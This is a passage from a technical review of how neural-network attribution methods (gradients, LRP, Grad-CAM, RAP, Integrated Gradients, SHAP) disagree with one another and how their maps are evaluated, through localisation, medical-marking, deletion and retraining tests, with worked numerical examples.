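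Overlap also has to be compared with chance. Two random rankings of n inputs share k/n of their top k on average. For the top 5 of 7 inputs, the average overlap is 0.71 and the minimum possible is 0.6.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Twenty-four thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, and looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs.

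The researchers then compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which average over orders in the same way as the Shapley–Shubik method.

On COMPAS, a data set that describes criminal defendants by seven features, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The gradient and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Top-5 overlap was somewhat better, but any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three.

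The methods disagreed more on a network that sorted news articles by topic. The comparison covered the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both. Even the gradient and gradient × input shared only 61% of their top words.

On 1,449 photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored regions matters, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments and the gradient methods scored single pixels. But LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related methods, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of their agreement comes from scoring segments and how much from their similarity.

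Sarpong and Commey cite the study for a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the text of the February 2022 version gives no such median. A median would also hide the main pattern, that some pairs of methods agree closely and others hardly at all.

In a separate survey, the researchers showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people. For each pair of methods, they had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings matched best. Even so, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement in their own work, 12 used personal rules of thumb to resolve it or had no way to do so.

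The six methods do not include Grad-CAM, Excitation Backprop or RAP, but the results for gradient × input also apply to LRP-0 in ReLU networks, where the two methods are identical.

### Comparisons that include LRP or Grad-CAM

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of this disagreement comes from how methods measure an effect, especially from their baselines. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, a person has the values (3, 2), and the averages in the data are (2, 0). With a baseline of zero, the scores are (3, 2), so x₁ ranks first. With the averages as the baseline, the scores are (1, 2), so x₂ ranks first. Across many people, however, the two scores for x₁ always differ by 2, so they are perfectly correlated.

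The COMPAS data showed the same pattern. The methods ranked features differently for individual defendants, as Krishna and colleagues had also found. But when Koenen and Wright correlated each feature's scores across defendants, most methods agreed closely, with the exception of plain gradients.

They also trained networks on simulated data in which they knew each feature's true effect. After they centred the data on zero, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients and the methods based on Shapley values mostly agreed. Gradients did not track the true effects, and LRP-αβ tracked them only moderately when they were linear and poorly when they were more complex. Gradients did much better at picking out which features mattered. In another simulation, where only half of 20 features were relevant, they identified that half nearly perfectly when the effects were linear.

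Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Their evidence supports this for simple tabular data with additive effects and uncorrelated features, but it doesn't cover photographs or convolutional networks. The poor result for LRP-αβ has a different cause, the unequal weight it gives to positive and negative relevance. A perfect correlation across people is also little help to someone who sees only one ranking for one person.

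Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared LRP with the gradient, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method, which alters pixels and records the change in output. Their networks had learned to play video games through reinforcement learning. The researchers added up the scores on each object in the game and compared these totals rather than individual pixels.

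The broad findings were the same for all four methods. In Pong with two balls, changing the rewards changed which ball was favoured in every method's maps. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, every method showed that two of the four learning algorithms produced players that relied heavily on the bricks. The methods differed much more in how much weight they gave to the objects and the background. In Pong, the gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps each put over 60% of their total on the background, while LRP put the most on the objects. Beylier and colleagues take this as support for LRP, but a map that concentrates on objects isn't necessarily more accurate. The perturbation maps, which come from actual changes to the image, also favoured the background.

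*Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) mapped where methods agree on images of blood cells infected with malaria. It compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which weights each channel by the class score the network gives when that channel masks the image. Two methods counted as agreeing on a pixel if its score in each map was more than one standard deviation above that map's average. On EfficientNet-B0, the two methods agreed on the centre of the parasite and disagreed around its edge. On ResNet-18, most of the disagreement lay inside the parasite. Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP disagreed at scattered single pixels.

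These pictures show where two maps differ but not how much. The threshold for disagreement depends on the average difference between the two maps, so some pixels normally exceed it even if the maps are nearly identical.

The comparisons of Excitation Backprop and RAP with Grad-CAM described earlier measured how well each map found labelled objects or ranked pixels for removal, not how well the maps agreed. Their results put only loose bounds on that agreement. In the VGG-16 test by Nam, Choi and Lee, the success rates imply that Grad-CAM and contrastive Excitation Backprop both found the target in at least 70.8% of cases, but their highest scores could still have been on different parts of the object.

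Suppose one linear layer follows the two-position layer from the Grad-CAM example. Plain Excitation Backprop then gives the positions (0.73, 0.27), while Grad-CAM gives (4, 0). Both methods rank the first position higher, but only Excitation Backprop gives the second a nonzero value.

### Why two maps differ

Changing a single choice is often enough to change which input ranks first, as earlier examples from the small network show.

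| Change | Map before | Map after |
|---|---|---|
| Question: gradient to gradient × input | (1, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 0) |
| Baseline of Integrated Gradients: (0, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Sign: LRP-0 after scrambling, signed to absolute | (2, 1.5, −9) | (2, 1.5, 9) |
| Smoothing: gradient to SmoothGrad | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 0.2) |

The same scores can rank x₃ last or first, depending on whether a user sorts them from highest to lowest or by absolute value. Krishna and colleagues ignored signs when they selected the top features, so their overlap measure can count two maps as agreeing on a feature even when it is evidence for the class in one map and against it in the other.

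Smoothing doesn't change the order here, and it made little difference for the seven COMPAS features. But on photographs, Krishna and colleagues found that all pairs of gradient methods disagreed strongly, including the gradient and SmoothGrad. This fits the erratic gradients that Smilkov and colleagues saw in an image classifier.

The layer at which a map is computed sets its resolution. An LRP map can rank individual pixels within a block that has only one score in a Grad-CAM map. Adding up the LRP scores within each block before comparing the maps removes this difference in resolution, but the two layers still represent different things.

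Some disagreement arises because a single method can be unstable. Kanamugire and Djoumessi found that Grad-CAM maps of clean and slightly corrupted images had a rank correlation above 0.9, and that the correlation fell as the corruption increased. Stability can also depend on the class. In Elangovan and Ting's chest X-ray study, the overlap between InceptionV3's early and late maps for COVID-19 was 0.72 with LayerCAM but only 0.40 with Grad-CAM++. If a method's maps vary at random, they can't agree closely with another method's maps, so it makes sense to measure how well each method agrees with itself before comparing two methods.

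### When disagreement is informative

When the aim is to find errors, disagreement between two methods is informative only if they estimate the same quantity. Integrated Gradients with 20 steps and with 300 steps estimate the same integral, so a large difference means that at least one estimate is poor. The gradient, (1, 3, 0), and gradient × input, (4, 3, 0), are different quantities, so the difference between them doesn't mean that either is wrong.

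Differences between methods with different aims can still reveal something about the network. LRP-0 gives x₃ a score of 0, while the z⁺ rule gives it 3.23. Together, these scores show that x₃ has a positive contribution and that something cancels it. A difference between gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline shows that the gradient changes between the baseline and the image. Drawing such conclusions from two heatmaps requires knowing what each rule calculates.

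### What the impossibility results rule out

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain mathematically why methods disagree. They show that eight methods, including all six in the study by Krishna and colleagues, fit a simple model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. The gradient uses tiny changes to the input in every direction, SmoothGrad uses larger random ones, and Integrated Gradients scales the whole input between zero and its actual value. This account fits the two pairs of methods that agreed on the COMPAS data.

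Their "no free lunch" theorem compares the network f with a class of simple models, such as linear ones. Let d be the largest error that the best simple model makes anywhere in the input space. Then any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has a largest error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. The proof finds the input where the explanation is worst and builds a neighbourhood that includes it.

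For example, suppose f(x) = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. An explanation fitted near x = 1 is the line y = x. It is exact for all positive inputs, but at x = −1 it predicts −1 when the true output is 0. The line y = 0.5x + 0.25 has the smallest maximum error of any line, 0.25, so d is 0.25. If f is linear, d is 0 and the theorem does not rule anything out.

Han and colleagues exclude LRP and Grad-CAM from their framework, LRP partly because it can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Excluding all of LRP is too broad, because their result for gradient × input also holds for LRP-0 in ReLU networks. The theorem does not cover the z⁺ rule, Excitation Backprop, RAP or Grad-CAM.

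Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a different kind of limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that have both completeness (the adding-up property of Integrated Gradients) and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity requires that, if the function is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score its own function would give it alone.

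The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Under these conditions, no test based only on an input's score can distinguish two kinds of local behaviour better than random guessing in the worst case.

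Two functions of one input show why:

f(x) = 0.5·x

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so with a baseline of 0, every complete method gives x a score of 1 for each. But raising x slightly above 2 raises f and lowers g. The gradients at x = 2, which are 0.5 for f and −1 for g, show this difference, but they don't reliably predict the effect of larger changes.

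The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight data sets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to chance. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, which is a harsher test than reading a map by regions, as people usually do.

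This theorem limits what the scores from complete and linear methods can reveal about the model. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. But Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy the theorem's requirements, and the limit would hold even if all complete and linear methods gave identical maps.

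*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that gradient explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if one can assume that the model is simple or robust. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead.

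*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns feature rankings across several equally good models. If two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and another on the second. A ranking faithful to each model must then change from model to model, so it can't be stable. The paper's remedy is to average over many models and not rank such features against each other.

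### Why agreement does not show correctness

The z⁺ rule and RAP rank the inputs of the small network identically, with x₃ first. Their agreement does not confirm that y depends mainly on x₃, because both rules make the same error of not subtracting what x₃ takes away through h₂.

The malaria study has a similar problem. Kanamugire and Djoumessi count it as stronger evidence that a pixel is important when two methods mark it "independently", but Grad-CAM and Score-CAM add up the same channels and differ only in the weights. With the channels (4, 0) and (1, 3) from the earlier example and positive weights, the first position scores higher unless the second channel's weight is at least twice the first channel's. Similarly, the study's version of SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines.

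*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree about a network by training the network for agreement. Close agreement may then reflect the training objective, so it can't serve as an independent check on the maps.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to share an error. In Breakout, LRP, gradients and perturbations all showed that players trained with two of the four algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, relied on the bricks. Beylier and colleagues then changed the bricks' colour. At some stages of training, these players lost nearly all their score, while players trained with the other two algorithms were hardly affected.

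## Whether the maps fall on the object

Localisation tests compare a map with an outside reference, usually a hand-drawn box or outline around an object. If the network relied on the object, such a test can show that a map is in the wrong place, which a comparison between two methods cannot do.

### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of Excitation Backprop with the pointing game. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the chosen class, and the final score is the share of hits, averaged over the classes. People label the objects, so a map can score a hit on one even if the classifier failed to recognise it.

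The pointing game is easy when one large object fills the picture. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.5% across all the VOC07 test photographs. The difficult photographs are a better test because their targets are small. The table gives GoogleNet's results on them, next to its error rates on another task, drawing a box around the whole object.

| Method | Pointing game, difficult VOC07 photographs (higher is better) | Box errors, ImageNet (lower is better) |
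|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 42.6% | – |
| LRP | 50.2% | 57.8% |
| Excitation Backprop, plain | 60.4% | 38.7% |
| Gradient | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Class activation mapping (CAM) | 61.9% | 48.1% |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 72.3% | 57.0% |

The contrastive version led the pointing game by more than ten points, while the plain version did no better than the gradient. The contrastive version also came first on COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, scoring 48.3% on the difficult photographs against 37.1% for the plain version.

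LRP's score of 50.2% is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues, who ran software from LRP's inventors, don't say which rule or settings they used. They probably didn't use composite LRP, since early applications used one rule for the whole network. If they used LRP-0 or LRP-ε, the score is practically a second result for gradient × input. If they used the z⁺ rule, the ten-point gap between LRP and plain Excitation Backprop would come mainly from the two methods stopping at different layers. Either way, we can learn little from the score about the LRP that people use today.

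### Finding a point and covering an object

For the box test, the same researchers drew the tightest box around all the pixels whose scores exceeded a threshold. The threshold was a multiple of the map's average score, and they tuned the multiple for each method. They then divided the area this box shared with a human-drawn box by the total area the two covered, and counted a result below 0.5 as an error.

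The ranking is very different here. Plain Excitation Backprop makes the fewest errors, and the contrastive version makes almost as many as LRP. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive version usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for the pointing game but not for drawing a box around the whole object.

Suppose an image is a strip of ten positions, with an animal at positions 3 to 8. One map covers most of the animal, and another marks only its head.

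| Map | Highest point | Box | Overlap with the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | 5 | 3 to 7 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| (0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 4 to 5 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |

With the average score as the threshold, both maps pass the pointing game, but only the broad one passes the box test. Lowering the threshold to zero doesn't enlarge the narrow map's box, because the map has no other positive scores. For contrastive Excitation Backprop, the best multiple of the average score was 0, the lowest value the researchers tried, which suggests that its boxes tended to be too small.

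If a picture contains two animals, a broad map may cover both, and its highest point may lie on the wrong one.

The same trade-off appeared when the researchers used the maps to find the part of a photograph that a phrase describes. The plain version's first choice was right for 28.5% of phrases and the contrastive version's for 26.2%. For regions smaller than a quarter of the image, the contrastive version did better, with 21.2% against 15.0%. The better version for localisation therefore depends on whether the user wants to find a small object in a crowded scene or outline a large one.

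### How much of the map lies on the object

A third kind of test uses all the scores. Kohlbrenner and colleagues divided the positive relevance inside the object's box by the total positive relevance in the image. For a map that gives every pixel the same score, the result equals the fraction of the image that the box covers, so large boxes produce high results for any method. The table includes only objects whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image.

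| Method | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same score everywhere | 10.0% | 12.8% |
| z⁺ rule | 16.3% | 30.6% |
| LRP-0 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Guided Backprop | 21.2% | 31.2% |
| Composite LRP | 30.7% | 39.7% |

This version of composite LRP uses α = 2 in the convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first layer. It has the best result on both Pascal VOC and ImageNet. Of the two simple rules, LRP-0 does better than the z⁺ rule on Pascal VOC but worse on ImageNet.

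According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the z⁺ rule tends to mark every kind of object in a photograph, whichever class it explains. This matters less on ImageNet, where each photograph has only one labelled class, than on Pascal VOC, where photographs often show several kinds of object. They say LRP-0 does worse on ImageNet because VGG-16 is deeper than CaffeNet, which makes the maps noisier. Composite LRP largely avoids both problems.

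Composite LRP's advantage over Guided Backprop almost disappears when large objects are included. Over all ImageNet photographs, composite LRP puts 71.4% of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 71.0% for Guided Backprop and 54.7% for a uniform map. The score also doesn't measure how much of the object a map covers, so a map with all its relevance on one pixel of the object would score 100%.

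Nam and colleagues tested RAP with a related measure, the outside–inside ratio. In its basic form, it divides the average positive score outside the box by the average inside it, so a lower ratio is better. They also turned each map into a mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold, and compared the masks with outlines of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. These are the results for VGG-16.

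| Method | Outside–inside ratio | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.341 | 62.23% |
| z⁺ rule | 0.474 | 55.78% |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.524 | 50.86% |
| Guided Backprop | 0.427 | 49.87% |
| Gradient | 0.619 | 49.30% |
| Gradient × input | 0.691 | 44.01% |

RAP leads on both measures, though the choice of threshold may have helped it in the mask test. The test used the average score as the threshold for maps with only positive scores, and zero for maps with both signs. RAP's equal subtraction pushes weakly scoring neurons below zero, so a threshold of zero removes much of the background. Gradient × input scatters small scores of both signs over the background, and the same threshold probably keeps about half of them. On Pascal VOC photographs, gradient × input's masks classified 50.0% of the pixels correctly, no better than chance. Nam and colleagues report that their results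 are stable with other thresholds, such as the median, so the choice of threshold is unlikely to explain RAP's whole lead.

In an extended version of the ratio, negative scores improve the result if they lie outside the box and worsen it if they lie inside. RAP gets 0.252 and LRP-αβ 0.616. This measure favours RAP because it penalises negative scores on the object, whereas LRP's negative scores mark evidence against the class, which can lie on the object.

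### Maps and experts' markings in medicine

In medical images, the reference is an area that specialists have marked as diseased. *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) compared maps from 14 gradient and relevance methods with these markings on 81 photographs of retinas with diabetic damage and 52 cross-sectional scans for macular degeneration. The study averaged the maps of five networks for each of two network designs. It also adjusted the display of each method to match the markings as closely as possible, so the comparison shows every method at its best.

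Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad matched the markings best on the photographs. On the scans, Guided Backprop, Deep Taylor Decomposition and five versions of LRP did about equally well. Guided Backprop's success is surprising because its maps changed little when researchers scrambled a network's weights. The networks only had to decide whether a disease was present, so the maps didn't have to distinguish one object from another. A method that brings out small, sharp details will find many small lesions on a retina even if its maps carry little information about the class.

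Composite LRP, which did best on everyday photographs, did less well on prostate tissue. *Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek et al., 2025) used biopsies from ten patients and a classifier based on VGG-16, and measured how much of each map's total lay inside the areas pathologists had outlined as cancerous. Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM clearly beat composite LRP, CAM and occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records the change in output. When the researchers kept only the highest scores, composite LRP's agreement with the pathologists barely improved. They suspect that it focuses on features outside the outlines. Comparing the map with the outlines can't show whether those features are errors in the map or real evidence that the classifier used.

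*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), a larger study of chest X-rays, compared Grad-CAM with radiologists in the pointing game on 520 findings from Stanford Hospital. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the reference area 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM hit it 57.5% of the time on a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and 38.1% on a transformer. The results depended heavily on the finding. On DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM located enlarged hearts in 96.4% of cases at the hospital that had supplied the training images, but thickening of the lung's lining in only 5.3% of cases at two hospitals in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is an easy target because it is big and always in about the same place.

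Chapagai and colleagues then asked whether a plausible map indicates a correct decision. This matters because about half or more of the networks' reported findings were false alarms. For each reported finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. The table shows how often a correct report from DenseNet-121 scored higher than a false alarm, where 50% is chance. The confidence measure is the distance between the logit and the threshold for reporting a finding.

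| Hospital | Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

The maps were informative only in Hanoi, and even there less so than the network's own confidence. At the training hospital, discarding the half of the reports with the least concentrated maps raised the share of false alarms from 63.6% to 64.8%, so trusting the more plausible maps would not have helped a doctor there.

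The share of a map that falls on the chest is a crude measure, because a map can lie entirely on the chest and still miss the disease. A more precise measure might work better, but it would require the location of the disease, which nobody has marked on a new patient's X-ray.

### Why a hit does not show what decided the output

A well-placed map can also mislead when the classification is correct, because the classifier may have relied on something other than the object. Suppose a classifier recognises 100 huskies, 70 by the animal and 30 by the snow. A method that always mapped the true reason would score 70% in the pointing game. A program that outlined the most prominent animal, without access to the classifier, could score 100%.

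RAP's mask results show that this is a practical concern. Nam and colleagues compared RAP with systems that other researchers had trained to outline objects. One of them, DeepSaliency, reached an overlap of 62.12%, close to RAP's 62.23%, and another reached 64.22%. These systems outline objects without using VGG-16, so their masks can't explain its decisions. Nam and colleagues present the comparison as a strength of RAP, which needs no training with outlines. That is a strength if the aim is to outline objects, but for judging explanations, the comparison shows that a method can score high on this test without using any information about the classifier.

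This shortcut is harder in photographs with several objects. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, a method that points to the same place for both classes can hit at most one of them, unless the animals overlap. The contrastive version's 72.3% on the difficult VOC07 photographs is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to the class than RAP's overlap on ImageNet. But that score doesn't show which part of the cat mattered, or whether the classifier also used background objects such as a sofa.

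A miss can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues show a failure in which the map for "sink" highlights the tap, and suggest this happens because taps and sinks usually appear together. But if the classifier has learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map correctly shows what the classifier used, and the test still counts it as a miss. The maps for skis that highlight ski poles raise the same problem.

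One can check whether a classifier relies on the object before using bounding boxes to judge its maps. Kohlbrenner and colleagues replaced either the object's box or everything outside it with average colours and recorded how far the logit fell. In both collections, covering the object lowered the logit more, especially when the object was small. By this measure, the classifier relied more on the object than on the background on average, which makes their comparison of LRP rules more credible. But an average over thousands of photographs can't show what the classifier relied on in the particular photograph a user normally wants to explain.

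The eye study found that experts' markings can miss regions that a network uses. Ayhan and colleagues replaced small patches of the scans with noise, starting either with the areas that the ophthalmologist had marked or with those that a map ranked highest. At first, the network's output for "diseased" fell at a similar rate in both cases. Once the marked areas were gone, continuing from the markings lowered the output little more than replacing patches at random, but continuing from the maps lowered it further. The networks were also using the fovea, the centre of the retina, which the ophthalmologist had not marked, so a map that highlighted it would have scored worse against the markings.

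In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) examined whether hits in the pointing game are generally related to the effect of deleting a map's highest-ranked pixels first. They tested eight methods, including Grad-CAM and LRP, on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. All eight scored between 80% and 93% in the pointing game, but the correlation between hits and deletion results, calculated separately for each method, lay between −0.05 and 0.09. They advise against using the pointing game to evaluate explanations. The correlations are limited because they compare different photographs, and how fast the output falls depends on the photograph as well as on the map. Still, they do not support the assumption that a map whose peak lies on the object has found the pixels that matter most to the output.

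## Whether the marked pixels drive the output

Faithfulness tests alter either the pixels a map ranks high or those it ranks low, and measure how the output changes. They don't require an outline of the object, so a map that marks snow can score well if the classifier relied on snow. Their weakness is that the altered images are unlike any the classifier would normally receive.

### Deletion tests

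A deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores and records the output after each step. If the map is good, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first, and stay high for as long as possible when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so the output should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under its output curve.

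The table shows y in the small network before any removal and after setting one, two and three inputs to zero.

| Map | Order of inputs | Highest first | Lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, gradient × input | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 7, 3, 0, 0 | 7, 7, 4, 0 |
| Gradient | x₂, x₁, x₃ | 7, 4, 0, 0 | 7, 7, 3, 0 |
| z⁺ rule, Excitation Backprop, RAP | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 7, 7, 3, 0 | 7, 4, 0, 0 |

LRP-0 does best in both directions. With the z⁺ rule, Excitation Backprop and RAP, the first step removes x₃, which doesn't change the output. This result is only weak evidence about real classifiers because, unlike the small network for these inputs, they aren't linear.

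A deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so it gives the same result for (4, 3, 0) and (100, 1, 0). The result also depends on the value that replaces a removed pixel. If x₁ is replaced with 4 instead of 0, removing it has no effect and x₂ becomes the most important input. The replacement value plays the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients, so a test that paints pixels black favors methods that compare the image with black.

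### Images unlike any in training

A photograph with thousands of blanked pixels is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the blanked pixels held no evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there and the original network couldn't use it.

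One response is to replace pixels more gently. In their 2022 critique of the scrambling test, Binder and colleagues replaced patches of each image, 15 pixels wide, step by step with the same patches from a blurred copy. Several LRP variants and Guided Backprop clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

The advantage belongs to the LRP variants that reduce the noise of LRP-0, not to LRP as a whole, since gradient × input is LRP-0 in a ReLU network. Guided Backprop's success, despite its failures in the scrambling test, shows that a map can do well here without depending on the class. In a photograph with one main object, sharp details of that object are likely to matter for whatever class the network chose.

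Blurring also leaves colours and rough shapes in place. If a network recognises a lemon by its yellow colour, blurring the lemon may hardly change the output, and a map that correctly marks the lemon will score badly. Binder and colleagues also measured the softmax probability, which can fall because the evidence for another class has grown.

### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic response, ROAR (remove and retrain):

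1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after random removal.

The new network was trained on images with blank pixels, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains a fall in accuracy. The method takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, which required them to make 540 altered data sets and train five networks for each setting.

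The gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores from each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. This is possibly because squaring stops positive and negative scores from cancelling. If a pixel's gradient is 2 in one copy and −2 in the next, the average is 0, but the average of the squares is 4. The study did not include LRP, Excitation Backprop or Grad-CAM.

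ROAR measures something different because it tests a retrained network, not the one that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues showed the difference with artificial data. Each data point had 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and the researchers deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative inputs first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly when these inputs were removed without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

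Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR because it exposed a bad ranking. But all 16 inputs shared a strong noise term, so a linear model can use the uninformative inputs to subtract noise from the informative ones. Statisticians call uninformative inputs used this way suppressors. Removing them harms the original model, so a map that marked them would describe that model correctly. ROAR measures which pixels a new network needs to learn the task, whereas the ordinary deletion test, despite its faults, measures which pixels the existing network uses.

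Another problem is that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from the pixels around them. Removing the pixels marked by a smooth map deletes whole areas, which leaves the network no nearby pixels to fill them in from. Smooth maps may therefore score well whether or not the original network relied on those areas.

Experiments on CIFAR-10's small photographs support this suspicion. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found Grad-CAM among the best methods in ROAR and Integrated Gradients weak, despite its axioms. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop didn't lower accuracy until 70% of each image's pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's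 own method, InputIBA, but smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so at least part of Grad-CAM's lead came from its coarse maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related test, ROAD.

### RAP's removal test

Nam and colleagues tested RAP by removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly, and set 100 pixels to zero at each step, up to 4,000. On both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, accuracy hardly fell with RAP's rankings but fell quickly with those of other methods that give negative scores.

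The result shows that the pixels with RAP's most negative scores are mostly dispensable. But 4,000 pixels are only 8% of a 224 by 224 photograph. RAP has to find a small part of the background that doesn't matter, which is fairly easy if one large object fills the centre. Removing pixels from the corners first, without using the network, might also do well, but Nam and colleagues did not report that comparison.

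The test is also unfair to methods whose negative scores mean evidence against the class. With the small network's output weights scrambled as before, LRP-0 gives (2, 1.5, −9) for an output of −5.5. Input x₃ has the lowest score but the most influence, and removing it raises the output to 3.5. A test of dispensable pixels should start with the LRP-0 scores nearest zero. Starting with the most negative scores is appropriate for RAP, where a negative score means low influence.

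Nam and colleagues did not report the opposite test, removing the highest-ranked pixels first. Their experiment therefore does not show whether the pixels RAP ranks highest drive the output or whether RAP ranks the remaining 92% of the image sensibly.

### Searching for the regions directly

One can also search directly for the regions that do best in the test, instead of computing a map and testing it afterwards. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each image into 64 regions. A greedy search starts from a baseline image and repeatedly restores the region that raises the class probability most. Their own method, TRACE, first looks for a good set of eight regions by sampling many sets and favouring regions that often appear in the best ones, then uses the greedy search to rank the rest.

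The table shows areas under the curves for photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly. RISE is an older method that averages random masks, weighted by the class score each mask produces.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 |

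The two searches score best by a wide margin, but they choose regions by the quantity that the insertion test measures, so their scores are best treated as an estimate of what is attainable. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends this kind of reference for deletion tests, using both a random order and a search for the best order. The gradient map scores far below the searches. The greedy search runs the network about 4,000 times per image, while a gradient needs one backward pass.

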